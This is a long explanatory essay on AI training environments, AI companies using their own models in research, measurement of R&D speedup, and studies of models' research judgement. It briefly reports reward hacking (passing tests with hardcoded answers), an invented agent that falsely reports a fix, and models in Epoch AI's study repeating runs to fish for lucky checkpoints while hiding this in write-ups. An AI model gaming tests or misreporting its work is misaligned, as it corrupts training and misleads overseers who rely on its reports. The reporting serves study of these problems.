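AI companies build some environments themselves and buy others. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 (rare) |
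| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for three months | Hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million |

Sole use of an environment costs four to five times as much as shared use. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task. Coding environments often contain a single task because restoring an old version of a project is cheap.

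Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480. If a company uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if companies pay for better ones, but by this arithmetic a faulty $200 task could still waste more than ten times its price.

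Total spending on environments is large but well below spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing power in 2026 was about $19 billion.

Some of the money goes to work unrelated to code. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites to train an agent that uses the internet on a customer's behalf. Barber and Denain found that office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was a major area of growth.

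Investors and suppliers have since put more money into simulations of office work. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports on a start-up that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, including jobs in customer support, accounting and healthcare administration. Another company, micro1, planned to spend $1 billion on company data for similar simulations.

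Mercor hires experts to help train AI. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of AI foundation models. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October, about four times the figure at the end of 2025. These totals include revenue from other kinds of training data as well as environments.

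These purchases seem to conflict with Paleka's claim that AI companies put off nearly everything except automating research, though Paleka makes an exception for work that earns money. Still, coding and mathematics came first, and Kourabi and Patel report that coding environments remained the most in demand. They also found that teams at Google DeepMind were particularly interested in machine-learning tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that a company buys training for AI research itself, but without the amounts we can't tell how high a priority it was.

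### Turning machine learning into practice tasks

A machine-learning competition is already close to an RL environment. Suppose a competition supplies the details and sale prices of 10,000 houses. A developer can give the model 8,000 complete records and hide the prices of the other 2,000. The model writes a program that learns from the first group and predicts prices for the second, and a script scores the predictions by their average error.

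Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University have automated most of this work. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes their collection of 5,758 environments, nearly all from datasets and past competitions on Kaggle. For a competition, their software downloads the files and the original rules and writes a task description. It also generates one script to separate the public data from the hidden answers and another to compute the score, then runs both on a sample entry and tries again if they fail. Finally, a language model checks for leaked answers, poor data and tasks that a trivial rule could solve. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a similar system in which people also review the tasks and remove those with faulty labels or scoring.

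Tasks in these environments usually have numerical scores rather than a simple pass or fail. One task might be scored on accuracy and another on the size of an error, so the Frontis researchers convert the scores to a common scale. They also give the best attempt in a group much more weight than one that barely works, because an engineer who tries 50 programs usually needs only the best. The main drawback is that an attempt may have to run for minutes or hours before it gets a score.

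After training on these tasks, the researchers' model won medals in 61% of its attempts at 22 Kaggle competitions, up from 39% for the model they started with. Both models used the same search software, and the researchers had excluded competitions that overlapped with the test. Some of the gain probably came from imitation, because the model first learned from 26,259 examples that included solutions by stronger models.

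RL can also work for this kind of task with a fairly small model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), researchers ran each program during training and used its competition score as the reward. A program that failed completely scored −10, and one that got partway earned a little credit for each recognisable sign of progress in its output. The small model had the best final result on 8 of 12 tasks, counting the best of 128 attempts at each.

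Kaggle tasks leave out much of what AI researchers do, such as choosing the question, collecting the data and deciding how to measure success. About 87% of the Frontis tasks involve sorting items into categories or predicting a number, which is very different from training a large language model. Barber and Denain mention environments that are closer to AI research, including one based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But that contest also has a goal fixed in advance, so it trains machine-learning engineering much more than research judgement.

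### What tests miss

A test checks only what its writer thought of. A model's fix may stop the calendar program from crashing on 29 February but make it take ten seconds to open, and the model will still get full marks if no test measures speed. Other tests are too strict and reject good solutions. If a hidden test calls a function named "is_leap" and the bug report doesn't mention that name, a model can fix the bug and still score 0.

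These faults are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a more realistic replacement for an older benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after this review. Some tests were too strict, some let incomplete fixes pass, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. Developers use SWE-Bench Pro to measure models rather than train them, but they make training tasks from the same kinds of project records. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes rewriting unclear tasks and excluding those the developers could not repair.

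A model may also find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It might make the calendar program return a fixed answer for one date, or find the original programmer's fix in a later version of the project. GRPO would then give the cheat a weight of +1.73, the same as a real solution, and make the model more likely to cheat again. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. They said models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

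Even an honest solution that passes every test may be unfit for use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff examined 15 of the results, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to add to the project. The four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

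A larger study found a smaller gap. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the whole change than when tests alone determined success.

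These studies don't show that models are unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one try and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, whereas human programmers normally can. The newest model in the second study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so progress has not been limited to what the tests measure.

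Companies may be able to use AI judges to train models for more of these qualities. A judge could read a whole code change and score its clarity, or check that an accounting agent both reached the right total and followed the rules. METR considers it an open question how well such judges can replace tests. If they work well, a lack of automatic tests will hold back AI training in fields such as law much less than it has so far.

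How hard a task is to check depends mostly on the task itself. It is easy to detect that a program crashes on 29 February, but an AI company cannot find out within seconds whether a research direction was wise, however much it spends. But companies do choose which training environments to build and buy. A computer can check many expense reports as easily as a bug fix, yet companies bought coding tasks first. That choice may explain some of the delay in automating office work.

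## How do AI companies use their own models to build the next ones?

Programmers and researchers at AI companies use their own companies' models all day. This produces some of the practice tasks that the companies would otherwise have to buy or invent. Internal use can improve the next model by saving researchers time, exposing failures that staff can turn into tests and practice tasks, and letting the people who build a model judge it on work they know well.

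### From an engineer's complaint to the next model

Using a model for engineering work can save a lot of time. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have taken four years, so the work would probably never have been done without Claude.

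A model can also do much of the work of training another model. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" GPT-5.6 Luna, meaning that Sol ran the training after pretraining, though people still had to supervise many things.

A model's failure can improve the next model. In an invented example, a training run slows down by a third overnight, and an engineer asks the company's coding agent to find out why. The agent blames the most recent code change, reverses it and reports that the problem is solved, but the run is as slow as before. The engineer eventually finds a failing network card in one machine and complains to the team that trains the agent.

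That team can look up the whole session, including every command the agent ran. They save a copy of the code and logs from just before the agent went wrong, and write a program to score new attempts. An attempt passes if it identifies the faulty machine, and fails if it reports success without measuring the speed again. The team then gives the task to the current model 50 times, and it passes four times, which is a high enough pass rate for RL to work.

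A model trained on this single case might learn to blame the network card for every slow run. The team therefore makes 200 variations, with causes such as a full disk, a wrong setting or slow data loading. In some of them, the latest code change really is the cause. The team trains the next model on 150 variations and holds back the other 50 to test whether it has learned to diagnose slow runs in general. The engineer then tries the new model on the next real slowdown and complains again if it fails.

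Anthropic has built a test from real sessions in a similar way. It searched records from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that held up an investigation, and found 129. It then gave various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Anthropic used these moments to compare models, not to train them. A company could build the same kind of test from an agent's mistakes instead of a researcher's.

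Companies can also find failures that nobody has complained about. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This software looks for dangerous actions rather than poor engineering, but companies could turn records of either into tests.

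The people who build AI models can judge engineering work especially well because it is their own job. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Few of them could judge a nursing plan as confidently. AI companies also employ accountants and lawyers, but they have to explain any mistake they notice to an engineer before anyone can turn it into a test.

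A company can also learn from its staff that its product has fallen behind. The Decoder reports that Google let some Google DeepMind employees use Anthropic's Claude Code, probably because Google had no real alternative of its own. Google also set up a team to close the gap in coding tools. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* adds that the permission reportedly caused friction among employees over which tools to use. If a company's bookkeeping agent were equally far behind, its own researchers would be less likely to point it out.

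Internal use therefore favours programming and machine-learning engineering over most other work, but it probably does not explain how AI first became better at coding than at other tasks. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic adopted. By then, METR's time horizon had been growing rapidly for at least two years. Staff were using chatbots for short pieces of code then, so their complaints may have helped improve the models, but AI cannot have saved them much time.

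### What Anthropic measures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The figure covers code for working products and systems, and credits Claude only with lines that Anthropic can trace to it. It may be too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line and some of the remaining lines came from other automated tools rather than people. Anthropic's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

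In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, so people were typing very little of the code by then.

The amount of code per engineer has grown even faster. It was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The prospectus reports more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. Engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive in three months, and Anthropic had warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

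A better measure would cover all the work of making a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* attempts this, and also measures how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 records, which include messages between staff, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each category was, on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed.

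The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, so it collaborated with people on roughly two-thirds without leading. None of the work was fully autonomous.

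The percentage rose rapidly from February to August, but its exact value depends on a model's ratings of its own role and on how Anthropic groups and weighs the tasks. A company could split debugging into 20 categories and count choosing the next big project as one, even though that choice might matter more than all the debugging. Some of the July tasks may also have been jobs, such as long-delayed repairs, that staff took on only because Claude made them easy. Such jobs would raise the share of work that Claude leads, even if Claude hadn't taken over anything that people used to do.

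### What Google and OpenAI report

Google's AI tools generated 75% of its new code in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Human developers reviewed that code. Google also reported that agents and developers working together completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

Yet in October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration of the AI R&D process as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. Google's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

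Google's 75% and 88% are compatible because they measure different things. A programmer might ask an agent for a new function, reject its first plan and accept the second. If the agent then writes all 200 lines, they all count as AI-generated code, but the change still needed a person to steer it. The 75% also covers all of Google, most of which does not make AI models.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper also linked self-improvement to Google's faster release schedule.

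The two accounts differ partly in wording, because The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that only helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could also have produced major gains without speeding up progress, if those gains only made up for improvements getting harder to find. But the accounts still differ in emphasis, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks contain no measurement that would show whether anything had changed since October.

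OpenAI separates its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include how much researchers use agents and what this costs relative to the researchers' pay. Outputs include lines of code, experiments and an index of model ability. The distinction is useful because a company can spend heavily on agents that achieve little. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day, which would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 in a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

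The agents' success rate varied by task. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take an unaided person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. So even within an AI company, coding is not always the easiest part to automate. Inference code at a leading company is highly specialised and mostly private, so models may have seen few examples like it. OpenAI concluded that people are still central to AI development.

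### Why more code may not mean faster progress

Anthropic's engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, but METR estimated that the company's progress was only about twice as fast as before. Only a small part of the increase in code therefore seems to have contributed to better models.

Lines of code measure only quantity. An agent may write 300 lines where an experienced programmer would have changed ten, and a tool that a researcher uses once adds as many lines as one that the whole company relies on. Some companies also set targets for AI use. TechSpot reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Such a target gives employees a reason to use an agent even for changes they could make faster by hand. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, but the amount of code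 can still grow because code has become easier to produce.

Writing code is also only 25% to 35% of the work of developing software, according to Dubach (2026). By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would speed up the whole process by only 33% to 54%.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, pointed out that a strict bottleneck of this kind would also limit the amount of code. Kwa was giving a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. If engineers spend half their time on planning, discussion and review, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of each, then making coding instant would at most double the company's code output. An eightfold increase would require the other work to have taken no more than an eighth of their time, and a 45-fold increase no more than about 2%.

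That is hard to believe, so something else must have changed. Claude may have sped up planning and review as well, which would mean real progress, unlike the other possibility, that people may be putting much less thought into the extra code. One reader of Kwa's analysis reported something like the second case at their company, which could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

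Computing power may be a tighter limit than people's time. Suppose a team has enough chips for 20 experiments a month but runs only ten because each takes two days to program. If an agent can write the code in an hour, the team can run all 20. Even faster coding won't let it run more until it gets more chips or designs experiments that need fewer. Anthropic says that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power.

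This may help explain why the companies' findings differ. A company with idle chips and too few programmers would gain a lot from coding agents, while one whose experiments are already waiting for chips would gain little. The companies also have different models and measure different things, and none has published enough to show which difference matters most.

### Whether people know how much time AI saves them

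Another way to measure the speed-up is to ask staff. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its newest model at the time, compared with working without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

It is hard for employees to estimate how much more productive AI makes them, because someone who has used it every day for a year has to imagine doing the same project without it, and may forget the time spent correcting an agent or waiting for it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an article by Ryan Greenblatt, who would expect advanced AI much sooner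 if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also cited its own earlier finding that people are poor at answering such questions.

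Much of that research comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes how METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, established open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

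The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial shows how wrong people's estimates can be, but not how useful AI is now, because the tools date from February to June 2025 and are far weaker than today's agents.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported these results:

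| Group | Tools | Change in time when programmers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 programmers | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 original programmers | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The results suggest AI had begun to save time, but both confidence intervals in the follow-up include zero effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did participate withheld some tasks in case METR told them to do the work without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

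A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the programmer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

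METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Time was also harder to record because some programmers did other work while an agent ran, and a few ran several agents at once. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the same data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a large benefit from AI, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to gain most. All three figures are far below a fourfold gain, but the analysis could not include the tasks and people missing from the trial. The programmers were also using older models than Anthropic's staff were in March 2026.

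METR is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks and closer observation of how programmers work. Until one of these succeeds, no experiment will reliably measure how much current agents speed people up. The first trial is a good reason to doubt staff surveys, but it can't provide a better estimate of the speedup in 2026.

### What the companies gain from the numbers

Anthropic published its highest figures, for September's code share and the 45-fold increase, in a document for prospective investors. It had an obvious interest in showing them that its models were already speeding up its work. A company also has reasons to report a small effect. Google's finding of no significant acceleration comes from a safety report, where a large acceleration would have indicated greater risk. Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, where rapid self-improvement makes a laboratory look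 like a leader.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they publish their measurements to show the public how AI is developing inside the companies. That may well be true, and some of the results are unflattering, such as OpenAI's 75% failure rate on inference code, but the companies still choose what to measure and when to publish it.

Outside evaluators can see more but may not be free to share it. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain, because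 much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR could still disagree in public. It accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

### Faster programming under human direction

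One objection is that even very good coding agents only speed up programming and do not begin to automate research, because people still decide what to build, which experiments to run and when a result is good enough. The companies' own findings support much of this objection. Claude did none of Anthropic's measured work fully autonomously, people were involved in most of Google's code changes, and OpenAI's staff set its research priorities.

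Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but argues that research can still speed up because each person can direct far more work than before. It also suggests that models may eventually acquire research judgement, as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

The first part of this reply is convincing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled suggests that AI can speed up research a lot while people remain in charge. The comparison with jokes is weaker, because learning one difficult skill does not show that a model will learn another. The explanation of a joke is also much easier to check than a choice of experiment.

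Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now checks proposed changes too, and Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Employees working with Claude also come up with many more ideas than the company can pursue. This makes choosing the right ones more important, and Anthropic still relies mostly on people for that.

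## Does skill at coding extend to the whole of AI research?

If most AI research is a kind of programming, coding agents can already do most of it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes AI research as work such as optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and assumes that much of this reduces to software engineering. Researchers who spoke to Owen (2024) for *Automation of AI R&D* were more cautious, and thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas because AI struggled with reasoning, novelty and reliability.

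### What AI research consists of

Standard lists of occupations are too vague to show whether skill at coding extends to the whole of AI research. The closest job in O*NET is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone.

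Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the tasks under six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It described in more detail the decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

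Epoch AI rates each task by how much of it AI already does, but these ratings don't explain why some tasks lag. The table below sorts the six categories by the two things that made code so easy to train on, plentiful data and quick checks. The sorting is approximate because every category mixes easy and hard tasks.

| Category | Example | Available data | Time to check a result |
|---|---|---|---|
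| Build | Write the code for a training run | Enormous, in public repositories | Seconds or minutes |
| Run | Notice that a run is failing and fix it | Few public logs, though companies keep their own | Minutes or hours |
| Communicate | Write up a result | Many papers, few discarded drafts | Minutes for errors of format, weeks for a proper review |
| Analyze | Decide whether a small gain is real | Many published results, few failures | Hours or days, by repeating the experiment |
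| Design | Plan an experiment that would answer a question | Finished designs, few rejected ones | Hours to weeks |
| Decide | Choose which question deserves the chips | Very little | Months or years, if ever |

Skill at coding should carry over more easily to the tasks at the top of the table than to those at the bottom. However, an AI might not need to do every task. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might share results without writing memos, or make progress in ways that look nothing like current research.

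### Choosing experiments

Good programmers can try more ideas, which makes it hard to tell whether they also choose better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two skills. The tested model could only describe an experiment in words and interpret the result. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The model then planned its next experiment, and continued until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

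Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published a similar, unused one. The model being tested gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the small model predicts good writing in all nine languages. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the collection contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu. The model being tested has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how much to take from the other languages and which pages are junk.

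Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same limits, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard for judging the models. If that expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

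Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would match the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including the expert's pay.

The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Their final scores, regardless of chip time, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so models' speed at getting good results has recently improved much faster than the results themselves.

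The models were also weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake a chance gain for a real one.

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't introduce one either, and about 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. A test limited to forty hours on one chip may simply reward competent use of known ideas, so it can't show whether models could come up with better ones.

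### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

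On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and when training times were similar, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already knew.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own.

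The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so part of the difficulty is getting a good idea to work, even when a model has already learned it.

This comparison is demanding because SDPO is a success that its inventors chose to publish. Most human researchers would probably not invent anything as good with 3,000 GPU-hours either. Epoch AI has also tried only one technique so far. Still, the AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method, though Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest. The models differed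 in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

### Completing a project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less to start from. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model credit, and chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

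The agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, 9 of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The only technical fault that needed human help was a bug in the agent software. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

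But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the table-reading model, found that none helped and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

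The agents had the means to do better. Each finished with more than half its credit unspent, and AI reviewers repeatedly told them their drafts were weak, often for the same reasons the human reviewers gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But neither paper was borderline, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the model made nearly all the same mistakes.

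### Why the three results are compatible

TasteVal's best model is newer than those in the other two studies, but that explains only part of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected, and measured a multiplier of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78). The same model could choose experiments about as efficiently as a good expert and still fail to produce a publishable paper.

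The studies differ more in how much of the research people had already done before the AI began.

| Study | Supplied by people | Left to the AI | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Problem, data, score and a coding agent | Choosing and interpreting experiments | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
| Owen and Bye | Goal, score and a starting method | A new method and the code for it | 15% of the human method's gain |
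| Kirgis and colleagues | A question | Data, measure of success, experiments, argument and paper | 2 out of 6, "Reject" |

Access to the score seems to matter a great deal. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts could see their scores.

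Opus 5.0 made up for the missing score by building its own tests, often from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. Such tests are not enough in an open-ended project, where the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to make that decision themselves, and they accepted very weak evidence. Models therefore seem to have good research judgement mainly when they get quick feedback on how well they are doing, as they do when companies train them with reinforcement learning (RL).

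### What a scored attempt costs

RL needs many scored attempts, and research attempts can be extremely expensive. Suppose a company has $1 million to spend on attempts and makes eight at each task. Assume that all the chips below cost $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100. An attempt at a bug fix uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, followed by five minutes of tests on an ordinary computer at 50 cents an hour.

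| One scored attempt | Cost | Attempts for $1 million | Tasks, at eight attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | $7.54 | About 133,000 | About 16,600 |
| Small research problem, as in TasteVal | $282 | About 3,500 | About 440 |
| Search for a new method, 3,000 GPU-hours | $7,500 | 133 | 16 |
| Large post-training project, 20,864 H100-hours | $52,160 | 19 | 2 |

The last row uses a sample task from OpenRSI, a research group that is turning real model-development projects into tests for AI agents. One attempt would take more than three days on 256 chips. The last two rows leave out the cost of the model's own tokens, so the true number of attempts would be slightly lower. The second row is fairly typical of small research problems. In Vals AI's *RSI Index*, a model has one H100 for a day to find a better way to compress text, and listed attempts cost between $113 and $455.

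With 19 attempts, a model may never succeed. If it has a one-in-fifty chance each time, the probability that all 19 fail is 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%. The company would then have spent $1 million with no successes for the model to learn from. At the same success rate, 133,000 attempts at bug fixes would include about 2,700 successes.

Cheaper models would not close this gap. Nearly all the cost of a bug fix is for the tokens the model writes, while running the tests costs about four cents. Halving the price of tokens would almost double the number of attempts at bug fixes that the same budget would cover, but would barely change the number for the large project, because the chips it needs cost far more than the tokens.

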